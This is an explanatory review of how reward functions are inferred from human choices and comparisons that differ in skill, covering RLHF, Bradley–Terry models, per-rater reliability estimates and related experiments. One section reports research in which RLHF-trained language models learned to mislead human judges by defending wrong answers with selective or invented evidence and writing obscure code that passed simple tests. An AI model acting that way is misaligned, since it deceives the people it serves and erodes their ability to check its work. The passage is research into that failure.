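Better error models are most likely to improve the inferred reward when the reward function has only a few unknowns and each one visibly affects people's choices. This was the case in the Lunar Lander and grid experiments, and it is the case in many narrow engineering tasks. Better models are less likely to help when the reward function could take almost any form, because the inferred reward can then be badly wrong even with a very good error model.

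The value of a better error model also depends on which mistakes it predicts better. KL divergence is an average, so a researcher can lower it by predicting frequent, harmless slips more accurately. The driver's rare oversights contributed little to the divergence but hid most of the driver's dislike of the fine. The inferred reward should improve most from modelling rare but serious oversights, and situations where the most common choice is a mistake.

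Even the right model can't recover information that the behaviour doesn't contain. An observer who knew about the driver's 1% of oversights would need about two million trips to tell whether the driver minded the fine as much as 10 minutes' delay or 20. After 10,000 trips, though, the observer could rule out any delay shorter than about seven minutes as equivalent to the fine. This would matter if an assistant found another short cut that carried the same fine and saved eight minutes. An assistant with the wrong model would confidently take it, while one with the right model would ask the driver first.

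## What goes wrong when people compare options instead of acting?

A driver who couldn't plan a good route may still recognise one on a map, so comparing options seems to take less skill than acting. Developers of language models rely on this when they ask people which of two answers is better. But people can't reliably choose the better answer if they can't tell which one it is. When most of them make the same mistake, the inferred reward function ranks the worse answer higher.

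### How comparisons train a language model

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that explain people's choices. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

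The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is an answer's score. Running the formula backwards gives the difference in scores from the share P of people who prefer A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. According to Raheja and Pochhi's survey, several of the best known of these methods still use the Bradley–Terry formula.

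A judge's skill is the ability to tell which option is better. But even a judge with β = 0 is right half the time, so the formula can't represent a judge who is usually wrong.

### When most judges make the same mistake

Suppose a medical question has a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one. Novices pick the correct answer 30% of the time and experts pick it 90% of the time. They all want the correct answer, but most novices can't tell which one it is. The table shows what a reward model would infer at β = 1 from different mixtures of judges.

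| Share of experts | Judges who pick the correct answer | Score of the correct answer minus the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 60% | +0.41 |
| All | 90% | +2.20 |

If 20% of the judges are experts, the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher. A third must be experts for the odds of a correct judgment to be even. Taking a majority vote among novices makes errors more likely. A single novice is right 30% of the time, but the majority of eleven novices judging independently is right only about 8% of the time.

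On some questions, most people choose the wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested 90 students on 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The students were right 47% of the time on average, and only 19% were right on the hardest question. The questions were meant to be difficult, so these results don't show how often most people are wrong in ordinary comparisons.

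Assuming a lower β for everyone changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign, because dividing a negative number by any positive β leaves it negative. For the novices, the difference is −0.42 at β = 2, −0.85 at β = 1 and −1.69 at β = 0.5. If the method also favours small differences in score, a very low β can shrink the difference towards zero but can't reverse it. The advice from Ghosal and colleagues to guess low when β is uncertain therefore can't correct this mistake. A negative β would reverse the sign, but it would also reverse the novices' correct judgments on easy questions.

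The final stage of training can then exaggerate the mistake. Let λ be the weight on the penalty for changing the language model. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model originally gave the two answers equally often and learns only from novices. It then gives the correct answer 30% of the time at λ = 1, matching the novices, but only 3% of the time at λ = 0.25.

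### Lowering β only where bias is likely

Lowering β for some comparisons can change the sign, although lowering it for all of them can't. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β selectively to account for well-known biases. In one example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

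In their method, a language model estimates the probability D that a person's chosen answer reflects a bias. The method then gives that comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how likely a bias must be before β falls below a half, and k sets how sharply β falls. If someone avoids the mistake about Linda, their choice still gets a high β, even though the question is designed to mislead people. A method that estimated one reliability for each rater, or one difficulty for each question, would not capture this distinction.

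Suppose three people choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer. When the two answers have equal scores, each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to its β. The correct answer therefore ends up with the higher score if the β for correct choices is more than three times the β for biased ones.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four and trained a language model on the resulting comparisons.

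| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original language model) | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | about 1.7% |
| β set by the likelihood of bias | 67.6% |

The result in the second row held for fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1, as the formula predicts. The language model made the mistake far more consistently than the simulated raters, who were right 25% of the time.

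The improvement depended on how well the bias detector worked. For the 21 biases where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, the method gained over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The detector's task was to identify the more biased of two answers, and in this dataset the biased answer was the wrong one, so the detector's output largely determined which answer was judged correct. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector where it consistently chose the less biased answer. The method should help most when a computer can already recognise a mistake that people make, and it cannot replace expertise that nobody involved has.

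### What are people comparing?

People comparing two short clips of behaviour can judge them by what happened in each clip or by how good the decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though the first contains no damage.

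The usual model assumes that people compare partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the reward that a perfect decision-maker could still collect from that point. People should prefer the clip with less regret.

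In the two-move game described earlier, move A wins one point now and loses five later, while move B wins and loses nothing. Suppose a clip of A ends as soon as the player wins the point. Its partial return is 1 and its regret is 4, while both are 0 for B, so A looks better by partial return and B looks better by regret. A novice who doesn't foresee the loss can compare only the rewards in the clips and will tend to prefer A, while an expert can compare the decisions and will tend to prefer B.

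If the clip continues until the player loses the five points, the novice can see that A was a mistake. Seeing an action's consequences can therefore replace some of the skill needed to predict them. Knox and colleagues prove that the two models agree when both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task, and the results of actions are predictable.

To test which model fits people's choices better, researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Each person first learned a simple game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, then compared pairs of short clips of the van. The regret model assigned people's actual choices a probability of 57% on average (geometric mean), compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. When there were few comparisons, the reward functions learned with the regret model led to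 near-perfect driving more often than those learned with partial return. With many comparisons, both models led to near-perfect driving.

The regret model's advantage in prediction is modest, and it was measured in people who had been taught the game. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep. They also point out that the model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which will be less true of people with less expertise. A method that assumed regret would wrongly infer from the novice's preference for A in the two-move game that later losses don't matter to the novice.

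Assuming partial return causes a different problem. Suppose a traveller loses one point for each step of a journey. If we add two points to every step, the traveller gains one point per step instead, and the best plan is never to arrive. But this change doesn't affect the difference in partial return between any two clips of equal length, so we can't tell from comparisons between such clips whether the traveller should hurry or stay on the road forever.

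People's preferences also depend on who they think will be acting. A short road along a cliff is the better route for a perfect driver, but a clumsy driver should take the longer road inland. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about a self-driving car affect which clips of its driving they prefer. They showed one group a video of the car overtaking safely and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but faster in one clip of each pair and more cautiously in the other.

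People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the safe video (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The final analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they were extremely confident in, so the effect could differ in ordinary data.

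Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so there is no reason to think one group cared more about safety than the other. The groups differed in what they believed about the car, but a reward model would attribute the extra caution to a stronger preference for safety.

A judge's beliefs about how often an agent slips can affect what the agent learns from that judge. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent slipped (took a random step) and how often the judge expected it to. When the agent never slipped, it scored 7.9 on average after learning from a judge who knew this, and 3.5 after learning from one who expected it to slip half the time. When it slipped half the time, it scored −7.4 with a judge who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected it never to slip. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four slip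 rates tested.

### Do experts and non-experts prefer different answers?

Several recent experiments compare which AI outputs experts and non-experts prefer. In some, the two groups prefer opposite options, as in the medical example.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI systems and trained writers imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors. The judges, 28 trained readers from creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers, did not know which passages came from AI. When the AI worked only from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and below 1 favours the human writing). The general readers preferred the AI's writing (1.82). Reward models trained separately on the two groups' judgments would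 therefore learn opposite rankings.

When Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained the AI on each author's complete works, both groups of readers preferred its writing to the human writers'. The predicted chance of choosing the AI's passage for quality was 58% for trained readers and 70% for general readers. The extra training removed clichés and other habits that the trained readers had disliked. A judge's expertise may therefore matter much more for one set of options than for another, which a single β for each judge can't represent.

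Medical advice offers a clearer test, because researchers can check it against clinical guidelines. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed conversations between patients and two chatbots to 100 adults in Bangalore. One chatbot followed the guidelines. The other recommended treatments that are common in India but wrong for the condition, such as antibiotics for a cold. Half the participants had a university degree, and the others had no education beyond school.

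| Participants | Usually preferred the correct advice | Score difference at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 64% | +0.58 |
| Without a degree | 28% | −0.94 |
| Everyone | 46% | −0.16 |

These numbers are close to those in the invented example, and the pooled difference again has the wrong sign. Education is only a rough measure of medical knowledge, and the participants all worked at one institution. But a second experiment suggests that many of them lacked information rather than wanting a different outcome. Raghunath and colleagues added a sentence of explanation to the correct advice, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. Among 100 new participants, preferences shifted towards the correct advice at both levels of education.

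Experience doesn't always mean greater skill. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, asked nine eye doctors to compare an AI system's answers with other doctors' answers, without saying which was which. Senior doctors preferred the AI's answer in 36% of cases, doctors in specialist training in 55%, and the most junior doctors in 67%. The junior doctors had also been the most accurate at diagnosing the cases themselves, with 90% correct compared with 83% for the senior doctors, so they may not have been easier to impress. With only three doctors at each level, the differences could reflect personal taste as much as seniority.

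Laypeople can also miss differences that experts notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of medical chatbots, ten laypeople rated every system favourably.

The five physicians in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) made finer distinctions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate, and trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. With so few raters, neither pattern is firm.

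Similar gaps appear when people judge kindness. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% figure depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each reply, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one who disagrees.

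### When the answer is beyond the judge

A judge's skill also depends on the answers being compared. If a language model learns to make mistakes that are harder to spot, the same judge will be wrong more often.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After the training, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

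In that version of the reading task, people's overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The training had moved them into the range where more comparisons strengthen the wrong conclusion.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old, and they used two simple tests in place of human approval when training models to write programs. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the cause is general, since training that rewards approval also rewards mistakes that judges don't notice.

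Judges don't necessarily learn to distrust a misleading system. In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five of the difficult questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

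Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth was an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This also complicates the result from Bangalore, because although a short explanation can correct a mistake, people who can't check an explanation may find a false one just as convincing. So when someone changes their mind after reading an explanation, that is good evidence that they had made a mistake only if the explanation is true.

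### Mistakes, missing opinions and real disagreement

Some ratings may not reflect a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The paper distinguishes people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot, misread the task or have a real preference that is still unsettled.

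Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings are skewed in one direction, so they don't average out as random noise mostly would. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

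The rating scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some verdicts would also change by chance when a small group loses members. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. Consistency also doesn't imply skill, so this filter would keep a novice who always falls for the persuasive wrong answer.

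Other disagreements are about values or taste, and neither side is making a mistake. Suppose 70% of people say a joke is too rude to tell. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same difference of 0.85 as it does for the medical question that 70% of novices get wrong. Raheja and Pochhi also report a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify hidden types of rater. If 42% of people prefer an answer, the raters may be a mixture of experts and novices, or they may all find the choice difficult. Rankings of three or more answers can help identify the types, but they don't show which type is right.

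The literary experiments probably involve both skill and taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's judgment of a story as a weighted sum of features of the text. One group, largely ordinary readers, gave most weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary. Preferring readable stories is a matter of taste, not a failure to see what an expert sees. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers agreed with each other barely more than chance, so their choices don't reveal a single shared taste.

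Experts also disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, other people and language models classified texts. Experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Replacing novices with experts would therefore not settle the hardest cases, which may be ambiguous or may depend on how people understand the categories.

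Whether expertise should count depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who apply the developers' own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. If the ratings are evidence about a difficult fact, developers have good reason to prefer experts and may exclude everyone else. If the raters represent the public, excluding people for lack of expertise would undermine the reason for asking the public.

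A single comparison often mixes these roles, because a judge who picks the better of two medical answers weighs accuracy, clarity and tone at once. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing raters suited to it. Doctors could judge whether the treatment is right, and a representative group of patients could judge whether the tone is acceptable.

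## What can be done when the people supplying data differ in skill or are still learning?

Developers who want doctors to judge medical answers can check people's qualifications. Often, though, they know only who made each choice and have to estimate skill from the choices. They usually do this by giving each person their own β and estimating it together with the reward function, so that unreliable people have less influence.

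### One β for each person

In the two-move game, novices don't foresee the later loss that move A brings, and the observer tries to infer w, the weight that players give to this loss (really 1). The observer now assumes that person i chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵢ · (1 − 5w))), where βᵢ can't be negative.

If w is above 0.2, A is the worse move. The model can then match the experts' choices exactly, but the best fit for the novices is again β = 0, which treats their choices as coin tosses. If w is below 0.2, A is the better move, so the model matches the novices' choices and treats the experts' as coin tosses. The table shows the average log probability each explanation gives to a choice. Numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

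| Explanation | Expert's choice | Novice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A is worse, and novices have β = 0 | −0.090 | −0.693 |
| A is better, and experts have β = 0 | −0.693 | −0.582 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one loses 0.603 for each expert choice and gains 0.111 for each novice choice. The top row therefore fits better when there are fewer than 0.603 / 0.111 ≈ 5.4 novices for every expert.

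The remedy works well when there are as many experts as novices. After one expert and one novice have made 20 choices each, the correct explanation is typically about 19,000 times as probable as the wrong one. But with ten novices for every expert, the wrong explanation is about 25,000 times as probable as the correct one after 20 choices each, and the method discards the experts.

One expert can outweigh five novices only because experts are more consistent. They choose B 98% of the time, which is hard to explain as random choice, while the novices' split of 73 to 27 is closer to even. If the novices chose A 98% of the time, the larger group would determine the inferred preference. The method gives more weight to consistent people, who are often but not always more skilled.

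Even when the method follows the experts, it can't determine w from this one game, because a higher β with a smaller w fits their choices equally well. A second game, in which players can take or leave a free point, would make it possible to determine w, because the experts' choices there show that their β is 1.

### Demonstrators whose skill is unknown

Beliaev, Shih and their co-workers used the same idea to train a machine to act well by copying people of unknown skill. The method in Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learns a single good policy π* and assumes that each demonstrator mixes it with random actions:

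P(a) = ρ · π*(a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

The expertise ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the state. The method describes each demonstrator by their level in a few skills and each state by how much it requires each skill. Someone who is good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming can then have a high ρ when washing dishes and a low ρ when vacuuming.

In one simulated task with moving obstacles, only one of ten demonstrators was competent. Ordinary imitation scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, while the new method scored 0.91. The gains were smaller with real people. Six operators of varying ability guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, the new method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method. When both methods used all the demonstrations, they tied at 78%.

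Beliaev and colleagues also applied the method to king-and-pawn chess endgames played by people rated about 1000 to 2000. They divided the players into five groups by rating but didn't give the method the ratings or the rules of chess. Its estimates of expertise put the groups in the right order, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost tied. This suggests that agreement with other players can reveal who is stronger on average, but it doesn't show that the method can find the best move where most players miss it.

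Letting expertise vary by state made no difference in these experiments, but it helped in a simulated test with three unrelated tasks and three demonstrators, each an expert at one task and almost random at the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 overall, while the learned policy scored 0.70 by learning each task from its expert. When the demonstrators acted correctly half the time outside their own task, the best of them did slightly better than the learned policy (0.90 against 0.86).

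This model can't describe the novice in the two-move game, because adding random actions never makes a worse action the most common one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) allows for such mistakes. It assumes that each demonstrator acts with precision βᵢ, as if the reward were the true one plus a personal deviation εᵢ. The method estimates βᵢ and εᵢ along with the true reward, and demonstrators with a higher βᵢ have more influence on the reward estimate.

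They prove that standard IRL does only as well as the average demonstrator when everyone supplies the same amount of data. In simulated grid worlds, allowing for precision and deviation improved performance by 30.3% on average. For two Atari games, they combined a program's expert play with recordings of people playing, which had different colours and timing. Their method scored about 17% higher than the same algorithm without the estimates of expertise.

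The deviations εᵢ create a new ambiguity. In the two-move game, the data fit perfectly whether the true weight is 1 and novices ignore later losses, or the true weight is 0 and experts worry about losses that don't matter. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations, which favours a shared reward near the middle of the group. For example, if every β were 1, a small penalty on squared deviations would give w = 0.5 with equal numbers of experts and novices, and w = 0.1 with nine novices per expert.

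In the grid worlds, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's deviation at random around zero, so the mistakes tended to cancel out. If novices all overlook the same loss, their deviations are in the same direction and don't cancel. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method finds the true reward, and outside the grid worlds they measured only how well the learned policy performed.

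### Raters with different specialities

A rater's skill can also vary from question to question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replaced each rater's single β with a function of the two clips being compared. They simulated four raters, each reliable at judging a different kind of behaviour, and trained an agent on the raters' comparisons.

| How the method chose a rater | Balancing a pole | Walking |
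|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert for that comparison | 756 | 890 |

The scores are averages over only five runs, and those for the pole varied widely. The method was also given each rater's β for every comparison, so these results show how much knowing β would help. Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave open the problem of estimating it. They point out that some comparisons fall outside everyone's speciality, such as those between clips of two different kinds of behaviour. Asking mostly about similar clips avoids this but can produce uninformative questions. This approach raised the walking score to 950 and lowered the pole score to 580.

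*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate β for each rater from the comparisons, without test questions whose answers are known. This β runs from −1 to 1. A rater with a β of 0 answers at random, like someone who clicks through for the money, and a rater with a negative β tends to choose the worse option.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the raters and the options. Given the current scores, it sets each rater's β to

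β = Σ dᵢ / (2 · Σ κᵢ · dᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the score of the option the rater chose in comparison i minus the score of the one they rejected, and κᵢ is a positive weight from the previous round. It then recalculates the scores, giving more influence to raters whose β is further from 0, and repeats. The algorithm also fixes the average and spread of the scores, which the choices alone can't determine.

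In the formula, a rater's competence is β, which is positive for someone who usually chooses the higher-scoring option. But the scores come from the raters' own choices, so β measures agreement with the weighted consensus. Shejole and colleagues report that their method did better than earlier ones on real and simulated data, especially when many raters answered at random. Random raters don't consistently agree with anyone, so they are much easier to detect than raters who share a mistake. The researchers also prove that each round improves the fit until the algorithm settles, though it may not settle on the best possible explanation.

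### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

If someone reliably chooses the worse option, reversing their answers can provide more information than discarding them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this when training simulated robots. It gives each expert a trust value that plays the role of β. This value becomes positive if the expert's choices agree with the current reward model, approaches zero if they are unrelated to it, and becomes negative if they consistently oppose it.

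In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four simulated experts tended to prefer the worse behaviour. The method that used trust values succeeded about 85% of the time, close to the 100% achieved by training on the true reward. Two methods that didn't track individual experts had success rates near zero, and a third succeeded about half as often as the method with trust values. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing an expert who answered at random with one who tended to prefer the worse behaviour raised the score from 263 to 533, because the method could learn from the reversed answers.

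But allowing negative trust brings back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the two-move game, w = 1 fits perfectly with β = 1 for experts and β = −0.25 for novices, but so does w = 0 with β = −4 for experts and β = 1 for novices. Experts therefore lose the advantage they had when β couldn't be negative.

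Hosseini and colleagues choose the direction by starting with zero reward for everything and equal trust in everyone. The first update therefore works like a majority vote, and later updates reinforce the result. The table shows how often this found the right direction over 200 runs with each group of four simulated experts, compared with starting from large random rewards.

| Experts | Starting from zero | Starting from large random rewards |
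|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In a larger test with ten experts, starting from zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when there were equal numbers of each, and it chose the opposite of the true reward when reversed experts outnumbered reliable ones.

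Developers could settle the direction without relying on a majority by using information from outside the comparisons, such as questions with known answers or a rater whose skill they have already checked. The known answers must cover the questions where the direction is in doubt, because a novice who falls for persuasive wrong answers on harder questions will still pass a test made up only of easy ones.

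Reversal is also risky when people's mistakes depend on the situation. Novices who choose A in the two-move game would still take a free point if offered one. A method that had given them β = −0.25 would infer from that choice that free points are bad. Hosseini and colleagues tested experts whose preferences were consistently reversed, and say that one trust value per expert can't represent skill that depends on context.

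### People who are still learning

A person's skill can also change while they supply data. For example, a film service may want to learn what a new user likes while the user is still finding out by trying different genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer in such cases.

They first assume only that the learner has vanishing regret. Regret is the total reward the learner would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what they did earn:

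Regret after T choices = T · R(a*) − Σ R(aₜ).

Here a* is the best action and aₜ is the learner's choice at time t. Regret vanishes if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The learner can make any kind of mistake as long as serious mistakes eventually become rare.

An observer can then find the best action with a simple rule that assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. An assistant that follows this rule repeats the learner's choices one step later, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. When the best action depends on the situation, the assistant copies the learner's last choice in the same situation, and the extra regret is at most the number of situations.

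The observer can't recover the reward values this way. Suppose the user watches a thriller every night. This is optimal if thrillers are worth 1 and all other films 0, but also if every film is worth the same. The choices are identical in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases, however many nights of data it has. The assistant can safely recommend another thriller, but it will have no basis for choosing a film when there are none left.

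The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making informative mistakes. In the second version, the learner makes Boltzmann choices according to their own estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true values. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action and works backwards from the frequencies:

R(a) = (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions) / β + constant.

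Here p(a) is the share of choices that went to action a. The observer must know β, and the learner must have tried every action at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of these estimates, with one part for the randomness of the learner's choices and another for the learner's own errors about the rewards. If the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the observer's average error shrinks almost as fast. The bound is looser when some action is very rare, because a few more or fewer choices of that action then change ln p(a) a lot.

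Early mistakes can take a long time to fade from these averages. Suppose a player of the two-move game plays 100 games as a novice and then plays as an expert, with β = 1 throughout. After 1,000 games in total, the player has chosen A about 9% of the time, which gives an estimate of w = 0.66. After 10,000 games, the share falls to 2.5% and the estimate rises to 0.93. An observer who knew when the player had improved could ignore the first 100 games and get the right answer much sooner.

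Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer of a Boltzmann learner can also predict the learner's eventual behaviour, with a total KL divergence that grows only in proportion to β√T. For tasks with several situations, the conjectured limit also depends on the number of situations. They show that a result of this kind would limit the regret of an assistant that acts on the inferred rewards. Neither conjecture has a proof yet, and the paper contains no experiments with people.

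The assumptions fit someone who keeps improving until they understand the task, but not a novice who never learns to foresee later losses and whose regret grows with every game. A player who gets worse before getting better can still have vanishing regret, but an assistant that copies the player's last action will make the same mistakes in the meantime. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann version doesn't allow for limits on human reasoning, because the learner must eventually estimate every value correctly.

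### Keeping every reward that fits a known level of skill

Another approach is to specify only how much people's mistakes could worsen their performance, not how the mistakes arise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer sets a limit for each person on how far they might fall short of the best possible performance. A reward function remains a candidate if, under that reward function, nobody would fall short by more than their limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out candidates but can't restore any.

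In the two-move game, a novice loses about 2.9 points per game and an expert about 0.07. Suppose the observer sets the limits at 3 points for the novice and 0.1 for the expert, and knows that w isn't negative.

| Choices used | Weights that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Novices only | 0 to 1.02 |
| Experts only | 0.18 to 1.31 |
| Both | 0.18 to 1.02 |

The true weight, 1, stays in every range, and adding more novices doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over using a separate β for each person, which let a large enough group of novices overrule the experts. But the observer has to get the limits right. If the limit for novices were 0.5 points, no weight above 0.34 would remain, ruling out the true weight.

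Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards lead to nearly the right behaviour if the demonstrators' limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that behaviour. They prove a similar result for demonstrators who are all far from optimal, if their weaknesses differ enough that each wrong reward violates someone's limit. They also construct cases where their method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer, while a maximum-entropy method with a separate β for each person still has a constant error.

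The researchers tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the optimal policy appeared to fall short under the inferred reward, so zero is best. With one demonstrator, this gap was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for the maximum-entropy method. With 20 demonstrators, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.550, respectively. In another test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The new method ranked a fully correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

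The maximum-entropy method in the grid world used β = 1 for everyone, so the comparison didn't include methods that estimate each person's skill. The demonstrators also had complementary gaps in their knowledge. If all of them had missed the same shortcut, adding more of them wouldn't have helped.

Setting the limits may be the hardest step in practice, because knowing how much reward someone loses requires knowing something about the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. Tasks with known goals could also provide limits, if people's performance carries over from one task to another.

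### When one number per person is enough

A single β per person should work well when people make mostly random mistakes and differ mainly in how often they make them, as may be true of careless raters. It can also work when each person has a different systematic error, as robot operators with different bad habits might, because people then agree most often on the correct choice.

Fitting a separate β for each person doesn't correct mistakes that most people share, and can even make experts look worse than novices. Suppose 80% of medical raters are novices and the rest are experts, and a fifth of the questions have a persuasive wrong answer. On those questions, novices are right 30% of the time and experts 90%. On the others, everyone is right 90% of the time. If everyone answers the same questions and the novices' β is set to 1, the best fit gives the experts a β of about 0.89 and scores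 the persuasive wrong answers above the correct ones. The experts get a lower β because they disagree with the majority on the questions where the majority is wrong.

A separate β for each kind of question would help here. On the persuasive questions alone, the calculation from the two-move game favours the experts if there are fewer than about 4.5 novices per expert, and the novices if there are more. This example has four novices per expert, so the experts would be favoured. But developers would need to know which questions belong together and collect enough answers from each rater on each kind.

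When experts make a mistake more often than novices do, a correct estimate of overall skill makes the inference worse. Suppose that in one of the endgames where stronger players blunder more, strong players choose a drawing move over a winning one 60% of the time and weak players 40% of the time. With equal numbers of each, a method that weights everyone equally will find no preference between a win and a draw. A method that uses estimates from other positions, β = 3 for the strong players and β = 1 for the weak players, will infer that people prefer the draw.

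## Which richer models of human error does the evidence support?

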